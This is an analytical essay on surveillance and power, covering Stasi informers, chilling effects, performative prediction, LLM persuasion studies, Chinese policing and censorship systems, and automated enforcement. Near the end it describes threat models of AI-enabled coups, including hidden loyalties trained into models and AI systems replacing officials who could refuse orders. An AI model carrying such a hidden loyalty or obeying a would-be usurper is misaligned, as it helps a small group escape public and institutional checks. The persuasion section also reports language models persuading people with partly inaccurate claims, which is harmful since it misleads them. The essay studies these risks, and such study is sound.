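| Intention to vote, in 2005 and 2009 | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Monthly income | €84 lower |

These figures come from a 2019 working paper. Lichter and colleagues published a journal version in 2021 with the same overall conclusions.

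The effect on trust is small for any one person, but it was still measurable more than a decade after the Stasi closed. Before the Second World War, the neighbouring counties had not differed systematically in turnout, unemployment or self-employment, which supports the comparison. However, the result depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, without the pairing, people from places with more informers trusted strangers slightly *more*. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi may have placed more informers where trust was already high. This is plausible, but the simple comparison still doesn't support the finding from the border comparison.

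The timing suggests that the damage occurred while the Stasi still existed. The more heavily watched counties already had lower political interest in 1990–92 and lower turnout in the elections of 1990, two years before citizens could ask to see their files. By the mid-1990s, they also had higher unemployment and lower incomes. The effects were smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the system. Surveillance can evidently leave habits behind after the watching stops, as Foucault's reading would suggest, but here the habits were suspicion and withdrawal from politics rather than obedience to the old rules.

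These findings are hard to apply to machines. The Stasi's informers were friends and colleagues, so people who feared them had a reason to distrust other people. A language model reading everyone's messages gives nobody a reason to suspect a neighbour. It might damage trust in the government or the phone company instead. It could also strain friendships if people had to assume that a friend's phone was recording them. The East German evidence can't show whether machine surveillance would have these effects.

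The study also measures the effects of penalties along with those of feeling watched. An informer's report could keep a student out of university or stop a worker from being promoted. Lichter and colleagues found that differences in education explained much of the economic effect. They attribute those differences to lower trust, but some may have come directly from the Stasi's penalties. Every county had informers, so the study compares heavier surveillance with lighter surveillance and provides no direct evidence about a society with none.

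### Secret watchers and familiar cameras

Surveillance can't discipline people who don't know about it. Any chilling effect Penney measured began only when newspapers published Snowden's documents. People who had never heard of the NSA's programmes saw no chance of being detected by them, whatever the true chance was.

A government that advertises its surveillance may deter people, but they will hide what they think, as some of Karpa's respondents did. If it keeps the surveillance secret, it learns more but deters nobody until it acts on what it has found. Bentham's blinds are a compromise, because prisoners know that the inspector exists but not where he is looking. Governments can do something similar by announcing that they monitor messages without disclosing whose.

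People may also get used to being watched. In an experiment that Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues published in 2012, ten Finnish households lived for six months with cameras and microphones in their homes and software that logged their computer use. People gradually got used to the surveillance, even if they opposed it. The evidence from the Swiss experiment is mixed. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.2 points between the first prompt and the last, even though people felt increasingly watched. This rise was slightly larger than the drop caused by a single reminder. Over the same period, comfort with disclosing personal information fell, and comfort with searching hardly changed.

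People can get used to a camera in different ways. They may learn that nothing happens when they break a rule in front of it, lower their estimate of the risk, and stop complying. Or they may keep complying but stop noticing that they do. A camera that nobody monitors encourages the first response. A machine that reacted to every offence would make it much less likely, because people would keep seeing that the risk was real.

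Even ordinary cameras have some effect on crime. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime. This fits the compliance rule fairly well, because a car thief has time to look around and weigh the risk, while someone in a drunken fight usually doesn't.

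Much of this conformity is people obeying the law. A driver who slows down for a speed camera is responding to surveillance, but he had no right to speed, and other people are safer. Some caution about lawful activity is sensible too. Festic and colleagues point out that people who disclose less about themselves online may be making a considered response to a real risk rather than being frightened into silence. Researchers who only count missing searches or unanswered questions can't always tell whether people were being prudent or were afraid.

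Penney's result is harder to dismiss in this way, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and hardly any of the readers can have been terrorists. A driver who knows the speed limit can obey it without cancelling the trip, but nobody had told Wikipedia's readers which articles, if any, would attract the NSA's attention. Those who wanted to be safe had to guess which articles to avoid, and the safest choice was to read less.

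## How a watcher can steer people without force

The Wikipedia readers in Penney's study avoided articles that they could still easily open. A company that runs a search engine or a news feed could cause a similar fall in readership without frightening anyone, by moving the articles further down the page. Whoever decides what people see first, what they pay or what they are offered can change their behaviour without threatening them, and the people affected may never notice.

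Such a company's influence might come from what it knows about each person, or from its position between people and what they are looking for. More surveillance increases its knowledge but does not necessarily strengthen its position, so the case for fearing surveillance depends partly on which matters more.

### Zuboff's claim

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the business scholar Shoshana Zuboff argued that firms have turned knowledge of people's behaviour into power to shape it. Her later book chapter *Caveat Usor* sets out the steps. Online services record more than they need to run, such as whether someone uses exclamation marks or how strong the colours in their photographs are. Machine learning turns this "behavioural surplus" into predictions, which the firms sell to businesses that want to know what people will do. Competition drives the firms to collect more data,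 then more kinds of data, and finally to intervene in people's behaviour. Zuboff quotes a data scientist who compared this to writing music and said "we let the music make them dance". Firms intervene because they can predict behaviour best when they help to bring it about.

She calls the result "instrumentarian" power. It works through targeted messages, rewards and the choices that devices offer people, and it needs no soldiers.

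Critics object that she takes the industry's claims about its abilities at face value. According to Business Standard's *The art of tech poaching*, one piece of her evidence is a document in which Facebook boasted to advertisers in Australia and New Zealand that it could tell when a young person needed a "confidence boost". The document is good evidence of what Facebook wanted to sell, but it does not show that advertisements timed to a teenager's mood sold more than other advertisements.

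In a summary on Boing Boing (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow complained that Zuboff gives the technology companies "far too much credit". He thinks the real problem is monopoly. If a dominant search engine gave wrong answers, people would believe them because of its dominance, without any mind control. Bruce Schneier replied in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Schneier on Security, 2020) that surveillance and monopoly are both to blame.

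### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe how predicting can become intervening. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. If a video service predicts that a viewer will like a clip and therefore shows it prominently, the viewer is more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation app tells drivers that a road is empty and they fill it.

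A company can therefore make its predictions more accurate either by learning what people do or by steering them towards what it has predicted. Suppose a video service is wrong about what viewers will watch next 30 per cent of the time. A better model cuts this to 25 per cent, measured on viewers' existing habits. The company then fills everyone's feed with whatever the model predicts, viewers' habits become narrower, and the error falls to 10 per cent:

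error after the change = error on old habits + effect of the new habits = 25 + (10 − 25) = 10

Of the 20-point improvement in the model's accuracy, 5 points come from learning about viewers and 15 from steering them. The company can see from its records that the model is now right 90 per cent of the time, but it has no record of what viewers would have watched if they had been shown something else. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a company knows its users well.

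### Measuring the power to steer

How much a company gains from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this, which they define as

P = sup over f in F of [(1 ÷ N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]]

The sum Σ runs over every user u, and N is the number of users. F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and f is one of them. The user's present behaviour is z(u), and z_f(u) is what the same user would do under f. dist measures how far apart the two behaviours are, and E averages over chance, since people don't always act the same way in the same situation. sup gives the largest average effect that any change in F could have.

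Suppose a news app has 1,000 readers, half of them football fans and half keen cooks. A story about a strike is at the top of the list, and each reader has a 60 per cent chance of opening it. The app's owner can move it to second place by putting either a football report or a recipe above it. Here z(u) is a reader's chance of opening the strike story, and dist is the difference between two such chances.

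| Item above the strike story | Football fans who open it | Cooks who open it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (present list) | 60% | 60% | – |
| Football report for everyone | 20% | 40% | 30 points |
| Recipe for everyone | 40% | 20% | 30 points |
| Football for fans, recipe for cooks | 20% | 20% | 40 points |

If the owner must show everyone the same list, P is 0.30, and the story loses 300 of its 600 expected readers. If the owner knows who likes what and can give each group its own list, P rises to 0.40, and the story loses 400. In this invented case, most of the power comes from controlling the order, and personal data increases that power by a third.

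Hardt and colleagues show in a simple market model that a firm has the most power when it can treat each user separately. Competition reduces that power in their model, and if two firms offer services that users see as interchangeable, each firm's power can fall to zero. The model gives some support to both Zuboff and Doctorow, though few real services are interchangeable.

The formula measures power rather than harm. Moving a false story down the list would count just as much as burying a true one.

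### Moving one search result

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power on real search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their Google and Bing results during their ordinary searches. The researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months.

When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42 per cent of its clicks. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66 per cent. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but the participants made too few searches there to measure it precisely.

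The extension rearranged the results regardless of who was searching, so these effects required no personal data. They also help to explain a 2017 antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its results while displaying its own prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Amazon has favoured its own products in its recommendations, according to research cited in *Agentic AI* (2026).

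Eighty people are a small sample, and clicking on a different link is a minor change in behaviour. Someone who wants a particular shop will scroll down to it. People also click on the top result partly because they trust the search engine to put the best one there. A company that kept putting bad results first might lose that trust, and an experiment on a few dozen people's searches could not show that loss.

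### Personal data and persuasion

If knowing about a person gives power over them, an AI system that knows whom it is talking to should argue more persuasively than one that doesn't. The study most often cited for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

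When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they faced a human without them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more or less persuasive than the human opponents. Giving the facts to humans didn't make them more persuasive.

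The 81 per cent figure compares a machine that has personal data with a human who has none, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the machine. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless presents it as the benefit of personalisation. Measuring that benefit requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that result in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to +128 per cent. With only 150 debates in each of these two groups, the study can't distinguish a large benefit from none.

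A much larger study found a very small benefit from using personal data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put people's initial opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade each participant.

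| Change to the persuader | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of all three methods | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Personal data added about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved opinions. None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, not all of it true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

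After the correction, the two studies no longer conflict. Salvi and colleagues' wide interval includes small benefits, and Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure one. Other evidence is thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised AI appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals based on the wrong personal details did worse than generic ones in both experiments. A watcher who relies on automated profiles could make this mistake, because profiles like those of Chen and colleagues contained some false facts.

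Winning someone's trust may not change what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

### What more knowledge could add

These experiments gave the models much less information than a real watcher might have. A system that had read someone's messages for years could know about their debts, their quarrels and the friends whose advice they follow, and could infer traits they never mentioned. It might find arguments that it could not have found from their age, job and party alone. Nobody has tested persuasion with such data on a large scale, so the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found can't be taken as an upper limit.

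Personal data may also be more useful for making offers than for making arguments. Suppose a video platform promotes only creators who meet its conditions, and promotion is worth £20 a week to one creator, £60 to another and £100 to a third. Each will comply if the extra work costs them no more than the promotion is worth. If the platform sets the same conditions for everyone, it gets the most work by requiring £60 worth from each creator. Two comply, for a total of £120. If it sets separate conditions for each creator, it can get £180 worth. The platform's records may not contain these figures, but the platform can discover them by trying different conditions on different people.

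For now, there is stronger evidence that companies can steer people by controlling the channel than by knowing the person. The studies measured different things, though, and it is easier to change which link someone clicks than what they think about immigration. But even a very persuasive message needs a channel to reach people. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid survey would sit through a long political conversation with a machine. A company that controls a popular feed already has people's attention, and a government that controls one can remove a story, as Chinese censors do.

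AI assistants could combine both kinds of influence. In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) argue that technology companies have an incentive to place language models between people and the web. A search page still shows lower-ranked results, whereas an assistant may recommend one product and mention no others. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which uses data from a company that sells this kind of tracking, found that assistants' recommendations mainly affected people who had no recent contact with the brand. If that is right, assistants have the most influence over people who have not yet looked into the matter themselves.

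Warning people about AI persuasion helps only a little. According to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, people find a message about as persuasive when they know a machine wrote it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction's persuasive effect by 28 per cent.

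Limiting the use of personal data would leave much of this power in place. *Agentic AI* notes that European law requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not use profiles of people's behaviour. Users who choose this option no longer get a list tailored to them, but the platform still decides what goes at the top.

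## How governments use surveillance to choose whom to repress

Moving a story down a news feed has little effect on people who already want the government gone. A government can detain these people, have them fired or stop them from travelling, but it first has to identify them. That is hard in a dictatorship because people who fear punishment hide what they think.

### The dictator's information problem

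Under pressure, people publicly claim to want something other than what they privately want. The economist Timur Kuran called this "preference falsification". Suppose 60 per cent of the adults in a town would like to be rid of the mayor, but his critics lose their jobs. If an official goes door to door asking people whether they support the mayor, almost everyone will say yes. The mayor can't tell whether his real support is 40 per cent or 95 per cent. His opponents can't tell either, and each may think hardly anyone else agrees with them, which helps to keep him in office.

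Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called the ruler's side of the problem the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more harm a ruler can do to his subjects, the less he can believe their praise. He can't safely rely on fear alone, so he also buys loyalty with jobs, pensions and public works. He probably overpays, because he doesn't know whose loyalty he already has.

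A ruler who reads private messages can learn what people think without asking them, but only while they still speak freely somewhere he can listen. Karpa's respondents in Kazakhstan became less willing to answer after a single reminder that the government might be watching.

### From public spending to arrests

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) asks what a dictator would do with better information. Xu divides discontented citizens into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who make up most of the crowd. A dangerous protest needs both. The ruler can remove the radicals through targeted repression (coercion aimed at selected individuals) or keep the moderates at home by providing public services. He can provide services without knowing about individuals, because a clinic, for example, treats everyone. Bribing the radicals one by one is less promising, since they demand a lot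 and may take the money and protest anyway.

A hypothetical county with 100 radicals shows how information changes the choice. Arresting and holding one person there costs 100,000 yuan, and providing services good enough to satisfy the moderates costs 50 million yuan.

| Share of arrests that catch a radical | Arrests needed to catch all 100 | Cost of arrests | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 5,000 | 500 million yuan | Services |
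| 20 per cent | 500 | 50 million yuan | Equal |
| 50 per cent | 200 | 20 million yuan | Arrests |

Wrongful arrests also make new enemies, so a cautious ruler would want better odds than 20 per cent before switching from clinics to arrests. But if surveillance keeps improving, at some point the ruler will gain more from arrests than from providing clinics for the moderates, and will stop providing them.

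To test this, Xu used China's Golden Shield Project, a police programme whose first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Some areas completed this phase by 2005 and others finished later, so Xu could compare how their spending changed. Depending on the method, counties with a completed system then spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicted.

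The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received between 2008 and 2012. Political detentions there rose by about 0.1 per county per year, and because the average was only 0.13, the number nearly doubled. The figures come from lists that human rights groups compiled, with 4,531 usable cases over 12 years, and they surely miss many people. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

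The evidence that governments cut back on buying support is more mixed. After the first phase, welfare spending still grew in counties with completed systems, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere. Security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Education spending showed no clear change. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties had 2.4 per cent fewer hospital beds than expected but no fewer welfare centres or pupils. The largest shortfalls were in cotton and oil crops, which Xu treats as signs of less government support for farming. The cameras went up in towns, however, so another explanation is that the pilot counties were urbanising faster.

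Still, the finding is relevant to Mann's question of why rulers need willing citizens. If Xu is right, surveillance gives a dictator one less reason to keep ordinary people content.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Xu's spending data end in 2007, before Chinese police had much AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in *AI-tocracy*. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them to records of nearly three million government purchases. They made quarter-by-quarter comparisons of prefectures, which are larger than counties and smaller than provinces.

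When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of facial recognition in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The unrest may have led police to buy the technology, but a third factor, such as a sudden change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases.

The researchers therefore used the weather, which officials don't control, as a source of chance variation in unrest. On a day of protests across China, a thunderstorm may keep people at home in one city while people march in another. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. When the researchers used only the unrest explained by these combinations, they found a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

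They then asked whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy these systems where they expect trouble, so places with more of them could have more protests even if the systems work. Beraja and colleagues got around this by looking at how strongly prefectures reacted to protest-friendly weather. In simplified form, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × S + other factors

In a prefecture where the local police have already bought an average amount of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in how favourable the weather is to unrest raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police have bought one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the same change in weather raises unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations. The extra facial recognition reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter.

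This estimate is not very precise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, though the estimate is slightly larger and more certain when the researchers adjust for population. Unrest was also very uneven, averaging 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few prefectures account for much of the variation.

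Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition in a prefecture was not a matter of chance, and well-run prefectures might both buy more technology and have fewer protests. But facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, which weighs against this explanation. Cameras alone also had no clear effect, while cameras together with police facial recognition had a larger effect than facial recognition alone. Police's ability to identify people seems to matter, but the study can't show whether they then detained the protesters or whether people stayed at home out of fear.

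Beraja and colleagues also found that the purchases helped the industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 per cent. Many were for commercial customers, and these companies were more likely to start exporting. Spending on repression can therefore improve the technology, which makes repression easier. But the researchers caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. They estimate that three quarters of the weather's effect on unrest remains even with the larger stock of facial recognition.

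### What the Xinjiang app told officers to do

Facial recognition can identify someone at a protest. In Xinjiang, in north-west China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform also flags people who have never protested or broken a law. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a phone app from November 2017 that officers used to receive the platform's orders and report back. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and hired a security company, Cure53, to reverse-engineer it.

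The platform drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries and devices that detected nearby phones. Officials also visited homes and entered details by hand, including residents' height, blood type and religion, all linked to their national identity numbers. When a record met certain conditions, the platform sent an officer to investigate.

| Source | What caused an alert | What the officer had to do |
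|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | The person buying fuel was not the car's registered owner | Find out why, and judge whether it was suspicious |
| Electricity meter | A household used an "unusual" amount | Record a reason, such as building work, or "no explanation" |
| Phone network | A phone disappeared from the system | Ask why, and say whether police should look further |
| Travel records | Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Question the person or relatives about the trip and foreign contacts |
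| Checkpoint | A face, identity card or phone matched a listed person | Collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest |

The app also directed officers to look for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, and to investigate people only because a relative had a new phone number. One man, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall after his release from a detention centre. Police told him to stay away from public places, and when he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer said yes.

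Much of this required no advanced AI. The platform seems to have relied largely on simple rules such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate", although Human Rights Watch never had access to its central computers and can't say what else they do. The work also depended on many people. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from the work the platform generated.

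Xu expects better information to make repression more selective. The platform did select individuals, but the authorities used it in a campaign that put up to one million of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps. Xu assumes that wrongful arrests harm the ruler. A government that wants to break a people's religious and cultural life, or doesn't mind imprisoning innocent people, has little reason to reduce such arrests. It may then use surveillance to decide whom to detain first, or how tightly to restrict each of the others, without reducing the total number it detains.

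### Language models in policing, courts and censorship

Officers using the 2017 app had to find out most things by asking. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese authorities have since begun to use language models. Its authors wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with money from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments. That backing is a reason for caution about their broader conclusions, but the evidence includes procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements that other researchers can check.

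According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now has a role at every stage of criminal justice. Police use it for surveillance, and prisons use it too. The central government is pressing courts to use it for routine paperwork and to recommend judgments and sentences. The company iFlyTek supplies many of the language models. A defence lawyer may find it harder to appeal against a sentence if nobody can explain why the software recommended it.

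The state is also paying for models that can monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models such as DeepSeek handle these languages too poorly for monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. Speaking a minority language used to give people some protection because few censors understood it, and these models would remove much of that protection.

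Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship tools to smaller companies that must by law remove banned material. The tools can delete it within seconds, but people still make many of the difficult decisions. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies wanted staff for the cultural and political judgment that the software lacks. The researchers expect better models to reduce this need.

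*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes the same division of labour, in which AI screens content first and people decide unclear cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives an example from September 2025, after a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, but the colleague never received it.

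It is unclear whether AI has made all this cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security, in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. He finds no clear evidence that AI has reduced this spending since then. Agencies may use AI to read more messages for the same money instead of spending less.

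### How repression spoils the data

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a state represses people, the less its AI can learn from what they say. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". If fear leads everyone who dislikes a policy to praise it or keep quiet, a model trained on their posts will have few examples of criticism to learn from.

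AI censors less accurately where there has already been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Accuracy drops further in a crisis, when people start saying things they had kept to themselves and the government most needs accurate censorship. Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023).

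A government could train its models on posts from freer countries. Yang and a co-author argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies help AI systems used for repression. Law thinks they help only partly, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign sites. Newer language models probably weaken Yang's objection, since they can often work out an unfamiliar joke from context without thousands of similar examples. His argument also applies less to records of what people do. People can praise the government online without meaning it, but they still have to buy petrol and carry a phone. However, a phone's location reveals little about its owner's opinions.

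Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that however good its AI is, a government must still choose between harassing more harmless people, which angers them, and missing more real opponents. Local officials also adjust the figures to please their superiors.

The main example is China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, when demonstrators in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, but it also detained some protesters. Surveillance that failed to prevent the protests may still have helped the police punish people afterwards.

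In Iran, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people.

These cases show that surveillance does not reliably prevent uprisings, but they can't show how many smaller protests it prevented, which is closer to what Beraja and colleagues measured. Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, so the choice between them may matter less as models improve. Angry citizens also don't always force a government to retreat, as the scale of the detentions in Xinjiang shows.

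### What the Stasi knew in 1989

East Germany is the best-known case of a state that watched its people closely and still collapsed. Its collapse was not mainly due to a failure to identify its opponents. In a report of 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and put the hard core at about 60 people. In Xu's terms, the Stasi had found the radicals. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall was open.

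Most of the marchers were not on any list of dangerous opponents. Kuran explained such surprises by supposing that each person will join a protest once enough others have. For example, ten people might have thresholds of 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first goes out alone and the second follows, but the next two each need to see three others on the street, so the protest stops at two people. If one of the people with a threshold of 3 were slightly bolder and needed to see only two others, that person would join, bringing the total to three, and the rest would follow one by one.

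The police could have complete files on all ten people's opinions and still miss this, because nobody's opinion has changed. The bolder person may not know about the new threshold until the moment comes, in which case no record could contain it. In East Germany, many such thresholds probably fell in the summer and autumn of 1989, after Hungary opened its border and tens of thousands of people left for the West.

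The same example shows why arresting radicals can work. If the police remove the person with a threshold of 0, nobody starts. East Germany's leaders had the names of radicals, but they had become less able to arrest them. The Soviet Union, whose tanks had crushed an uprising in 1953, would not intervene again, and the government depended on West German credit, which mass arrests would have put at risk. The leaders also made poor use of what the Stasi told them. Erich Honecker, who led the country until that October, later said he had paid its reports little attention because the Western media carried the same information. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in Leipzig, but they let the march pass.

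Phone locations and messages could show a future government within minutes what the Stasi could not see, that unusually many people were heading for a city centre, early enough to close the stations and detain the organisers the same afternoon. This would have made a difference in Leipzig only if the leaders had been willing to use force and people or machines had carried out their orders. A government that needed neither credit nor troops from its neighbours would also have less to lose from a crackdown. But if a government had followed Xu's logic and let public services decline because arrests were cheaper, more people would be close to their thresholds for protest when its surveillance missed something.

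## Enforcement without officers who can refuse

In October 1989, East Germany's leaders had thousands of armed men waiting in Leipzig, but the men could have refused an order to shoot. A ruler who wanted to arrest a thousand opponents, open their letters and freeze their bank accounts would need clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can leak the plans, stall or refuse. Automated enforcement, in which a system detects and penalises breaches of a rule without an officer deciding each case, needs far fewer of these people.

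### Kapp's four days in power

On 13 March 1920, a brigade of right-wing troops occupied the government quarter of Berlin, and a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The elected government had fled. Kapp held the capital but could find hardly anyone to run it. Senior officials in the ministries ignored his orders. When he sent for money to pay his troops, staff at the central bank wouldn't release it without an authorised signature. About 12 million workers joined a general strike called by the Social Democrats and the trade unions, which left Berlin without trains, gas or electricity. Kapp resigned on 17 March and fled to Sweden.

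Some of the refusals had helped him, because people who are free to refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones. Before the government fled, its defence minister had asked the army to stop the brigade, and most of the generals declined to fire on fellow soldiers.

Refusal is also rarer than this story suggests. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told about 500 men that those who didn't feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, could step out. According to *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen stepped out immediately, and the battalion killed some 1,500 people that day. And one refusal achieves little if somebody else will do the job. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in under other commanders.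 A military court later sent him to prison.

Leaks are different, because one person is enough to expose a programme. Suppose each person who knows about a secret surveillance programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks within the year is 63 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 1 per cent.

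### Replacing the people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without winning over the soldiers and officials whom coup leaders have always needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade faster than anyone else could respond. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

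A modern Kapp could use such systems to draft decrees, pay salaries and run power stations without the ministries, provided the systems accepted his credentials. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the need for humans to carry out orders limits today's autocracies, because humans often balk at great cruelty. He fears a drone army with too few "fingers on the button". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that professionally trained humans are more likely than such drones to object to an illegal order, though Józefów is a reason to doubt that they are very likely to.

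A ruler is often held back less by actual refusals than by not knowing how many there will be. When ten thousand officers are ordered to shoot, each decides separately whether to obey, and nobody can be sure in advance how many will. Copies of a single AI model will mostly decide the same way, so a ruler who had tested the model beforehand could be fairly confident of the result. If the model did unexpectedly refuse, though, it would probably refuse everywhere at once.

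Enforcement without officers is still some way off for anything physical. Even with software to identify people for investigation, the authorities in Xinjiang needed a great many officials to knock on doors. Penalties imposed by changing a database need far less labour. In February 2022 Canadian banks froze around 280 accounts during protests by lorry drivers, after the government invoked emergency powers. A federal judge later ruled that the government was not justified in using them. Bank staff carried out the freezes, but software could have done it, and could do the same to two million accounts. The check provided by people who can refuse is therefore likely to weaken first for payments, travel permits and benefits, and last for arrests.

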